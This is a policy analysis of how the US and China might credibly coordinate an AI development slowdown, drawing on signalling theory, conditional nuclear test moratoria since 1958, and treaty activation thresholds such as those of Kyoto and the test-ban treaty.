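Spending a lot doesn't by itself make a signal convincing. A government with the stag hunt payoffs gains 2 if its rival's trust turns a joint race into joint restraint (4 instead of 2). A government with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first example gains 4, because it can race while its rival holds back (5 instead of 1). If both measure losses on the same scale, the second government will give up more to be believed, so a signal that takes the same amount from each can't separate them. Opening data centres to inspectors might separate them, because an honest government could lose 1 in secrecy while a cheating one could lose 5 by exposing the training run it meant to hide.

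In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed another approach, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. One side announces a small conciliatory step and invites the other to answer with a step of its own choosing. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the other has promised anything. If the other side responds, the next step is larger. The first side keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, and resists firmly if the other tries to take advantage. Supporters thought this could reverse the way arms races begin. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a study of the strategy, quotes the argument that states had built up their arms through a long series of unilateral steps, each provoking the next.

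Applied to AI, Osgood's approach might have the US first publish a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, then open one data centre to foreign inspectors, and then delay one training run by a month. The later, larger steps are conditional, but the first belongs to the state's floor because it doesn't depend on the rival. Taking that step unconditionally avoids a deadlock in which each side waits for the other. Some proposals for a pause would likewise have one country stop first.

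Osgood's advice conflicts somewhat with Kydd's. If a step is safe enough for a nervous government to take without any promise in return, a government that plans to cheat can probably take it too. The rival therefore learns little about the government's intentions from the early steps, although it learns how to respond. The later steps reveal more about intentions, because each is harder for a cheat to fake.

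### Etzioni's reading of 1963

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought President Kennedy had, in effect, tested this strategy in 1963, when he halted nuclear tests in the atmosphere and called for better relations with the Soviet Union. Etzioni found that Soviet leaders reciprocated several American moves. For example, they dropped their objection to UN observers in Yemen, and the US stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also said his country had stopped making strategic bombers. By autumn the two governments had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and Kennedy had approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

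By Etzioni's account, the process slowed because it was working. The Kennedy administration thought that Western hopes for further agreements were running too high. Allies, especially West Germany, were increasingly objecting, and an election was approaching. A government that starts such a process needs to prepare its allies and voters for success, which might be harder in AI, where companies and investors have staked large sums on faster progress.

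This is weak evidence for Osgood's theory, however. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war only months earlier, so both leaders already had good reason to reduce tension, and nobody can tell what they would have done without Kennedy's first move. Many of the steps also required little sacrifice, since missiles were already replacing bombers and the treaty still allowed underground testing. The events of 1963 suggest that a first step can start an exchange between rivals who both want one, but they don't show that it can persuade an unwilling rival.

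### Promising not to misuse a lead

How much a country fears losing an AI race depends partly on what it thinks the winner would do to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US could convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest worry that a frightened rival might start a war to stop the US from developing such AI first. By "restraint" they mean holding back from using this power, and their proposals would not slow AI development.

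Such a promise still matters for a slowdown, because if China believed it, being left behind would seem less terrible. In the stag hunt, if the payoff for being left behind rises from 0 to 1, China needs to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, rather than 67 per cent, before it will hold back too.

The promise is hard to make credible. An American government might sincerely intend to keep its word, but overwhelming power would change what it could gain by breaking it, and a later government might have different aims. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a threatened penalty prevents an aggressive state from exploiting its lead only if the penalty at least equals the state's gain from doing so. Sacrifices the US makes regardless of its later conduct don't help, since an aggressive government would make them too and exploit its lead later. The table sets out the main options.

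| Measure | Why a rival might believe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular diplomacy | Breaking them would damage the US's reputation | A dominant US might no longer need its reputation |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Their past conduct suggests what they want | They can change their minds or lose their jobs |
| Respect for sovereignty written into the rules that AI models follow | The models would refuse to help with an attack | Developers can't yet make models follow rules reliably |
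| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | A president would find it harder to act alone | A president can keep covert action from most of Congress |
| AI chips held in a foreign country | The host could seize or destroy them if the US broke its word | The US might take them back by force, or no longer need them |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | They couldn't carry out a first strike | They would have to make up much of the arsenal, and both sides would try to fool them |
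| Automatic shutdown of key American assets after a first strike | The punishment wouldn't depend on anyone's decision | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Of these, holding chips abroad seems the most credible. The US could keep using the chips remotely as long as it complied, so the arrangement could last indefinitely, and the penalty wouldn't depend on American voters caring about a broken promise to China. It would be hard to find a host that both governments trust and that could resist American pressure. Patell and Guest also rate this type of measure among the more promising, though they think it very unlikely that the US would accept anything so intrusive today.

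Laws that give Congress more control are less powerful but more realistic. A president can currently tell only eight congressional leaders about some covert actions, and ending that exception would make a secret attack harder to launch. Weapons that can't strike first are the least credible option for now, because nobody knows how to build a machine that can reliably tell who attacked whom. Reassurance could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for secret weapons designed by AI, other governments might conclude that such weapons were coming.

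Patell and Guest accept that no available measure would fully reassure a rival that was certain the US would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. A real rival is probably less sure of both, so several modest measures together could still partly reassure it. Patell and Guest leave open how the US and China could make such promises to each other.

### What each side believes about the other

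In September 2026, American leaders disagreed about slowing AI development, but they agreed that the US should not let China gain an advantage. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the US its competitive edge, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei, in the same essay in which he called for a slowdown, asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China and to crack down on smuggling. Chinese experts told Global Times that the two American camps shared a single aim, containing China.

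*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, provides the best evidence on wider Chinese opinion. It found that official reactions to Amodei's essay were harsh, but dealt overwhelmingly with how he and others talk about China and barely mentioned slowing down. Earlier in the summer, the head of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 AI workers had said safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered those statements, and no official attack followed. The contrast suggests Beijing objected mainly to the chip controls and the criticism of the Communist Party, although the harsher reaction may also reflect the essay's greater detail and its publication less than two weeks before a summit.

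Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism outside government about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Private remarks can be more candid than public ones, but these don't show what Xi would accept.

Public statements by Chinese experts are mixed. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports experts' warning that no winner could escape the risks of AI. The stag hunt rests on the same assumption, but state media would have reason to print the warning even if Beijing meant to race. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said on 2 December that "Development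 is paramount" and opposed restrictions based on "one concern or another". Xiao's proposals include shared testing methods and emergency contacts between agencies, but no slowdown. She criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda for the talks.

There is less evidence about ordinary citizens. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* found that students at leading Chinese universities were less likely to support a pause than Americans were in 2023, when two polls put American support between 51 and 61 per cent. These figures are old, and elite students may not be typical.

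### Whether the race is mainly an American story

Several writers think Americans have largely imagined the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to a 2017 Chinese plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which US technology and defence circles soon took up. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that could match people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence. They fear American policy could provoke the race it is meant to win. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) adds that the two countries want different things, with American companies leading in large models and software agents, and China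 in robots and other physical AI.

China has its own fear of falling behind. The Ideas Letter's *The People’s Republic of Techno-Optimists* connects Chinese enthusiasm for AI with the memory of industrialising late and suffering foreign domination. Chinese developers are also trying to reach the frontier. In June 2026 Tang Jie, co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, said that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Success seems to increase this ambition. After DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, Chinese leaders encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on one index, and Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow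 suit?* (2026) doubts that a country in that position would agree to slow down.

A country that builds advanced AI for economic growth may press on just as steadily as one that wants to dominate, so Americans who fear a race could be right about China's conduct but wrong about its reasons. The reasons matter because they affect what could change that conduct. A government interested mainly in growth would gain less from exploiting an American pause, and might slow down in return for chips or access to markets. If it is pressing on partly because it fears the US, new American restrictions will make it less willing to stop.

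Xiao suggests that the two governments avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions immediately before their talks. This would be an easy first step of the kind Osgood recommended. But by Kydd's reasoning, Beijing would learn very little from it, since an American government determined to race could also wait a few weeks before imposing the next restriction.

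## Conditional halts to nuclear testing, 1958 to today

Since 1958, nuclear powers have promised to stop testing weapons if their rivals did the same. They usually did so through a *moratorium*, a halt that a government declares without a treaty and can withdraw from. These halts are a close precedent for an AI slowdown, because each side feared that the other would use the pause to get ahead. One collapsed in less than three years, and another has lasted more than thirty.

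### The first moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the US and Britain to do the same, but it kept the right to resume if they didn't. The Soviets gave up little, since they had just finished a large series of tests and the US was about to begin one. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the Soviets had promised a halt "in bold headlines" and put the exception "in small type". The US went ahead with its tests, and the Soviets resumed theirs that autumn. The US had little reason to trust the offer, because a government that meant to test again could have made it as easily as one that wanted to stop.

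Eisenhower's letter also made the more useful suggestion that technicians from both sides work out how to monitor a halt. Experts met in Geneva that summer and agreed that a control system could detect tests. On 22 August, the day after they agreed, Eisenhower made a two-stage counter-offer in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958).

| Period | American promise | Conditions |
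|---|---|---|
| First year of negotiations | No tests | The other nuclear powers accept the principle of a halt with international controls; the Soviet Union doesn't resume testing |
| Each later year | No tests, on a reciprocal basis | The agreed inspection system is "installed and working effectively"; there is "satisfactory progress" on major arms control measures |

An outsider could check the main condition for the first year, because a large nuclear explosion is hard to hide. The later conditions were a matter of opinion. If Washington wanted to test again, it could always decide that progress on arms control had been unsatisfactory, much as the EU could always decide that some country's emissions cuts weren't "comparable".

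Negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and the US stopped testing that day, leaving a test series unfinished. Britain stopped too, but the Soviets tested on 1 and 3 November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that this freed the US from its offer to stop testing, but that it would hold off "for the time being" and reconsider if the Soviets didn't stop soon. They did stop. The moratorium survived because the Soviet tests allowed Eisenhower to resume testing but didn't require him to, whereas an automatic lapse of the American offer would have ended it in its first week.

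Eisenhower extended the American halt to the end of 1959, and the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did. Some Americans wanted the halt to end, including New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, who wanted to resume testing underground. Time magazine quoted him as saying "we cannot afford to fall behind" in nuclear techniques. The secretary of state, Christian Herter, preferred to continue the halt week by week. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, he wanted to say publicly that the U.S. had no present intention of resuming tests but reserved the right to do so.

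The public position was slightly harder than Herter's. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced that the US was "free to resume" testing from January 1960 and promised only to give notice first. He also complained that Soviet experts had refused to consider seriously whether instruments could detect underground explosions. Even so, the US, Britain and the Soviet Union went another twenty months without an announced test.

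France wasn't part of the negotiations. It tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. The Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and did so a day or two later, on 1 September 1961. It set off about fifty bombs in little more than two months, including the largest ever exploded.

President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied on 3 September by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests that would not require inspections. The Soviets continued testing, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume, which they did on 15 September. He did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

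### Why the Soviet Union left

Kennedy blamed the collapse largely on secret preparations. The Soviets must have spent months preparing such a large series while their diplomats were still negotiating. He said in March 1962 that the US now knew enough never to offer an uninspected moratorium again. The preparations explain why the Soviets could test so much so quickly, but preparing did not break any promise. Eisenhower had openly said that American laboratories would continue weapons research during the halt. Los Alamos scientists also secretly ran a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which they considered too small to count as tests.

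The French tests gave the Soviets a better legal excuse. They had promised not to test unless "the Western powers" did, and France was a Western power and an American ally. Soviet negotiators complained that the US could benefit from French results. But the Soviets kept to the moratorium for more than eighteen months after the first French test, so the French tests don't explain why they resumed testing when they did.

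The Berlin crisis fits the timing much better. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened Western access to the city. Kennedy announced a military build-up in July, and the Berlin Wall went up in August. When the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, it cited Western military preparations. But Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in early July, before Kennedy's announcement and the Wall. Soviet designers also had new weapons they wanted to test, so Berlin was probably one reason among several.

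The remaining explanation is that the moratorium had no treaty or inspectors. Inspectors would have helped against secret tests, but the Soviets resumed openly, and no inspector could have stopped them. A treaty with a notice period might have mattered more. If the Soviets had had to announce their withdrawal three months ahead, American laboratories would have had time to prepare, and the Soviets would have gained less from surprise. They might still have left, because by the summer of 1961 they seem to have wanted new tests more than they wanted American restraint. A conditional offer cannot keep a state from testing once it has that preference.

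### Kennedy's promise of June 1963

Less than two years later, on 10 June 1963, Kennedy made another promise without inspections. He said the US would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. He added that this was no substitute for a treaty. Negotiators from the US, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow on 15 July and finished a treaty in ten days.

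This promise was much narrower than Eisenhower's. Talks on banning all tests had stalled over underground explosions, which could be mistaken for small earthquakes. The US wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. A ban on atmospheric tests didn't need inspectors, because aircraft could collect the radioactive debris outside Soviet borders. The US also gave up little by making the promise, since both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could continue testing underground.

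Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before the speech, so Kennedy's promise may have contributed less to the treaty than Etzioni's reading of 1963 suggests. The promise did make it less likely that a new test would upset the talks. The usual problem of who goes first barely arose, because the US was already refraining and only had to say it would continue.

*30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, connects the ban with protests over the health effects of testing. The treaty banned tests above ground, underwater and in space. It did a lot to reduce fallout but very little to slow the arms race, and the US carried out well over half of its tests after signing it. Underdal's law describes the result fairly well, because the two governments banned only the tests they were both willing to give up.

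France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union used this as a reason to leave. The French programme had been a problem for the 1958 moratorium, but by 1963 both powers could get most of what they wanted from underground tests, so other countries' atmospheric tests gave them little reason to resume their own.

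### Gorbachev stops alone

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year whatever the US did, and would continue after that if the US also stopped testing.

The Reagan administration refused to match the Soviet pause. It said that the Soviets, as in 1958, had sped up their testing beforehand and could now stop with little disadvantage. American officials also doubted that they could verify a total ban. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* reports that a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

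The administration's strongest reason was that it wanted to test, which had little to do with Soviet conduct. The US was developing new warheads and researching nuclear-powered lasers for missile defence. It also held that it needed tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable for as long as it relied on them. Better inspections would have resolved the worry about cheating, but the administration would still have wanted to test. Reagan invited Soviet experts to watch an American test in Nevada, which might have helped to verify limits on testing but not to end testing.

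Gorbachev extended the halt several times without getting the American response he had asked for. In March 1986 he said the Soviet Union would not test until the US did. The US tested in April, and the Soviet government declared itself free to resume. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month, Gorbachev extended the halt again. In December he said Soviet testing would resume after the first American test of 1987. The US tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

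The US had carried out more than twenty tests while the Soviet Union did none. Gorbachev had therefore given up more than Khrushchev did in 1958, which should have made his intentions more believable. But American officials who thought the Soviets had done their important tests before the halt could still dismiss it as an empty gesture, and those who wanted to test had no reason to interpret it more charitably.

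The moratorium had some success outside the White House. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most tests for a year, provided the Soviets also refrained from such tests and accepted monitoring stations. The House dropped the measure that autumn, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

Meanwhile, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In July 1986 American seismologists began setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists gained similar access to the area around the Nevada site. The American instruments recorded earthquakes and other ground movements, which helped scientists learn how well they could detect small explosions in the region.

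These stations couldn't verify a ban by themselves. They belonged to a private project, and after testing resumed, Soviet authorities had the Americans switch off their instruments during tests. But the stations made it much harder to claim that Moscow would never allow American equipment near its test site. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites, and they later agreed on new checks for the 150-kiloton limit. The halt did not stop American tests, but it probably made these later agreements easier.

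### The halts of 1991 and 1992

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990. Kazakhstan closed its Semipalatinsk test site the following August after years of protest, and in October 1991 Gorbachev declared another one-year halt, which Russia kept to under Boris Yeltsin. France paused in April 1992. The US tested for the last time that September, just before Congress ordered it to stop.

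The American law began with a nine-month halt. It then allowed up to fifteen more tests, mainly for safety, and barred all tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". President George H. W. Bush disliked the restriction but signed it on 2 October 1992 because it was part of a spending bill he wanted.

The final clause made the American halt conditional on restraint by every other country, but a foreign test would only lift the ban, not oblige the US to test. President Bill Clinton decided in 1993 not to conduct the permitted tests, and said he would prepare to resume testing if another country broke the halt. When China tested that October, Clinton ordered preparations but carried out no test. France then broke its own halt with six tests in 1995–96, and the US still did not test.

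In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, which by the wording of the 1992 law ended the ban on American tests. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Since 1998 the American halt has depended on the choices of presidents and Congress rather than on the 1992 law. If the law had required the US to match any foreign test, India's decision to test would have restarted American testing, and Russian and Chinese tests would probably have followed.

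Governments had also negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion. Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996. It has yet to take effect because 44 named states must all ratify it first, as Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted on the signing's thirtieth anniversary. China, which had stopped testing that July, signed the treaty but never ratified it. The treaty gave governments a common definition of the testing they were refraining from and a monitoring network to detect violations.

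The treaty can't be the main reason the halts lasted, since several began four or more years before anyone signed it. A change in what governments wanted seems more important. The Cold War had ended, the former Soviet Union had lost its main test site, and the US no longer needed new types of warhead. American laboratories learned to check old warheads with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The laboratories' directors have certified every year since 1996 that this programme of checks is meeting its objectives, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

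The US also had an advantage to protect. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests, while China had carried out 45. If everyone resumed, Chinese scientists would learn much more from each new test than American ones. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) made this argument when they warned that American tests would prompt others to test and catch up. By this reasoning, a halt preserves the lead of the country with the most test data, so that country can show restraint without giving up its position.

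The rules also made not testing the default. In 1959 Eisenhower had to decide whether to extend a halt that was about to expire. Today a president who wants to test needs money from Congress and a working test site. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimates that resuming contained tests would take at least 36 months, which would give opponents time to object and rivals time to respond.

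### Testing "on an equal basis"

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin presented the withdrawal as matching the US, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and said it would test only if the US did first. The withdrawal matched the US by lowering Russia's legal commitment, when Moscow could have pressed the US to ratify instead.

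On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Taken literally, this means the United States would match other countries' nuclear testing, so its effect depends on what counts as a test.

| What other countries are doing | An equal American response |
|---|---|
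| Flying missiles without nuclear warheads | The US already does this |
| Experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction | The US already does this too |
| Very small secret nuclear explosions, as Washington alleges | Very small nuclear explosions |
| Large, openly announced explosions | None, since neither Russia nor China is doing this |

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said soon afterwards that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. The Foreign Service Journal interpreted Trump's reference to other countries as an allusion to a 2021 State Department finding that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very low-yield tests. Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* criticised the White House and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme, for still not clarifying what Trump meant. A week after the announcement,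 Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

In February 2026 the US made its accusation more specific. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty. China called the claim groundless and a pretext for American tests.

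The public evidence doesn't settle whether the accusation is true. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small tremors that day, twelve seconds apart. The network can generally detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these tremors were far below that level. The head of the treaty's organisation said its data couldn't show what had caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It found some signs consistent with an explosion, but noted that earthquakes can produce similar signals, especially when only one station records them.

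DiNanno said that China had hidden the explosion by *decoupling* it, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the rock. The US National Academies estimated in a 2012 report, cited by Liang, that this could make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions that small near old test sites, where they have earlier signals for comparison, but identifying the cause is harder.

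The importance of such a test also depends on its size. A test below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield devices, and one of 100 to 1,000 tons could help China improve its weapon designs. Its scientists would learn much less from an explosion barely large enough to sustain a chain reaction. The US could therefore respond to a small Chinese violation with tests that gave both countries more useful information than the violation did.

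In August, the State Department's Christopher Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume American explosive testing (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). The same month, the UN's disarmament chief warned governments that any resumption could trigger "reciprocal tests" (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Russia's foreign ministry called American statements about preparations a threat to the moratorium (РИА Новости 2026, *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям*).

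Washington was also working on better detection. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel and recorded them with seismic, sound and chemical sensors. NNSA (2026) said the data would help it detect decoupled nuclear tests. Better instruments should reduce false alarms, but they can do little when a government wants an accusation to be true.

States can check for nuclear testing without waiting for the treaty. Kimball (2025), director of the Arms Control Association, recommended that the five main nuclear powers hold technical talks on building confidence about activity at former test sites. In October 2026, CNN reported that Chinese and American officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) says that China raised the idea. 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) adds that the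 discussions covered test sites but were informal, and that Reuters couldn't confirm them.

The public moratoria were still in place in mid-November. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said that Russia intended to keep its moratorium but would have to respond if the US or anyone else tested. He thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, according to Lenta.ru's *В МИД предупредили об ответе на возобновление ядерных испытаний другими странами* (2026). He also denied that the US had or could have evidence of secret Russian or Chinese tests.

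### Which halts lasted

All the moratoria had conditions, so having a condition can't explain why some lasted. The table compares the other features that seem to matter.

| Halt | Could rivals see a breach? | Did governments still want the banned tests? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, 1958–61 | Usually, but small underground tests were doubtful | Yes, on both sides | The Soviets left after almost three years |
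| Atmospheric tests, from 1963 | Yes | Less, because they could test underground | Became a treaty that the US and Russia still keep |
| Soviet halt, 1985–87 | Usually | The US did, strongly | The US never joined |
| All tests, since the early 1990s | Yes, except very small ones | Much less | No open test by the US or Russia for over thirty years |

Being able to see whether a rival had stopped testing helped, but it was not enough. The United States could see that the Soviet Union had largely stopped in 1985, yet it kept testing. The lasting halts came when governments could do without the tests they were giving up, either because they could still conduct another kind or because they no longer needed new weapon designs. Making a halt conditional on the rival's then helped reassure each side that it would not be stopping alone, but did not make either side willing to stop.

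The halts also survived partly because presidents could choose whether to resume testing when a rival tested. Eisenhower tolerated the Soviet tests of November 1958, and Clinton tolerated the Chinese test of 1993. A rule requiring the United States to resume would have ended both halts. It would also have made the threat to resume more believable, which might have deterred those tests, but there is little sign that China planned its test programme around American conditions. A commitment that allows a response is safer than one that requires it when a rival may act for its own reasons.

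### How testing differs from training AI

A nuclear power could stop testing and keep all its weapons. Its security didn't depend on the next test, so a few months' delay did limited harm. An AI developer that stops training gives up its next model and the revenue from selling it. Test bans also didn't cause private companies to lose customers to foreign competitors. Governments would find an AI halt as easy to keep as the halts of the 1990s only if the benefit were larger or the fear of falling behind were smaller.

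A test ban protects the leader's advantage in a way that a cap on AI training would not. Suppose the largest American model used 10²⁷ operations in training and the largest Chinese one used 10²⁶. If both countries agreed not to exceed 10²⁷, China could increase its training computation tenfold while the US could not increase its own. A ban on all large training runs would avoid this, though China could still improve its methods and copy published ones. The US would therefore have less reason to favor an AI cap than a test ban.

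A training run is also harder to recognise from outside than a nuclear test. An underground explosion shakes the ground, while a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one serving customers. The Chinese case shows that even seismic evidence may not settle an accusation when the suspected breach is small. Accusations about training could be much harder to settle, because a government might split a large run across several sites or describe it as something else.

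The most awkward difference between nuclear testing and AI training may be the time needed to resume. An American president would probably need three years to prepare a full underground test, but OpenAI and Anthropic largely restarted training soon after their pauses in July 2026. A thirty-day notice period would give little protection against a rival that had spent the pause buying chips and designing its next model. That rival could begin a much larger run as soon as it was free to, with the same kind of advantage that the Soviets had in September 1961. To prevent this, an agreement would also have to cover preparations, for example by requiring both countries to declare new data centres and limit how many chips they add during the halt.

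## AI pauses and treaties that start only when rivals join

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in 1985 and waited a year and a half for the United States to stop too, but it did not. A government can avoid stopping alone by signing an agreement that binds nobody until certain other states have joined. The set of states that must join is the *activation threshold*. Most treaties among many countries have one, usually a number of ratifications (the formal acts by which states accept a treaty's duties).

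### Why a threshold makes joining safe

Suppose a treaty to slow AI development takes effect only when both the US and China have ratified it. In the stag hunt, restraint was worth the risk only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to follow. A country that ratifies this treaty can keep racing until its rival joins. Its payoff is 2 if the rival never ratifies, the same as without a treaty, and 4 if the rival does. Ratifying is therefore the better choice even if the rival has only a 5 per cent chance of joining. The threshold removes the danger of going first, but the rival could still cheat once the treaty is in force.

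With more countries, a threshold can also discourage free-riding. The economist Scott Barrett began modelling this in the 1990s to explain why some environmental treaties hold together and others don't. Suppose a country loses 1 by holding back, and each country that holds back brings a benefit of 0.4 to each of the four countries involved.

| Countries that hold back | Gain to each of them | Gain to each outsider |
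|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | No outsiders |

Three countries can form a stable treaty. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. The fourth country has no reason to join, because it already gets 1.2 outside the treaty and would get only 0.6 as a member.

A treaty that took effect only if all four countries joined would give the fourth a reason to join, since its refusal would leave everyone with nothing. But if it refused anyway, the other three would be tempted to go ahead without it, because 0.2 each is better than nothing. The fourth country can foresee this, so a high threshold works only if the others would let the treaty fail. The US and China would have less trouble with this, because two parties have no smaller treaty to fall back on.

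The economists Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice added a first stage in which countries choose how many must join before the treaty takes effect. In their model, the countries agree on a minimum, but only some of them then join. Those that plan to stay out still have reason to support the minimum, because they benefit when the others are bound by the treaty. A third country with ambitions in AI might support a treaty that required only the US and China to join, because it would benefit from the added safety while its own developers caught up.

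### What a required state can ask for

If a treaty can't start without a particular state, that state can block it or demand something in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. At first no country could block the treaty alone, because that would have taken more than 45 per cent of those emissions, and even the US had produced only 36.1 per cent.

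After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining countries had 63.9 per cent between them, so any country with more than 8.9 per cent could now stop the treaty from taking effect. Japan, at 8.5 per cent, fell just short, but Russia had 17.4 per cent. Later that year the other parties nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect in February 2005. Its rule had allowed it to start without its largest member, but only after several years and some concessions to Russia.

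The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty chose a much stricter rule. They listed 44 states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks, and required all of them to ratify before the treaty could take effect. Britain, China and Russia had pressed for a rule that would cover India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. India objected to its place on the list and refused to sign.

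Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect. The US, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. A treaty that needs so many ratifications could easily fail even if every state were willing. If each state had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only 41 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for a treaty that needed just two.

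Countries cannot request an inspection of a suspected test site under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until it takes effect. The US, one of the nine states whose ratification is still needed, therefore could not use the treaty to check its accusation that China had set off a secret explosion in 2020. But the signatories did build the treaty's monitoring network while they waited. Countries that had signed an AI treaty could likewise start exchanging information and trying out inspections before it took effect.

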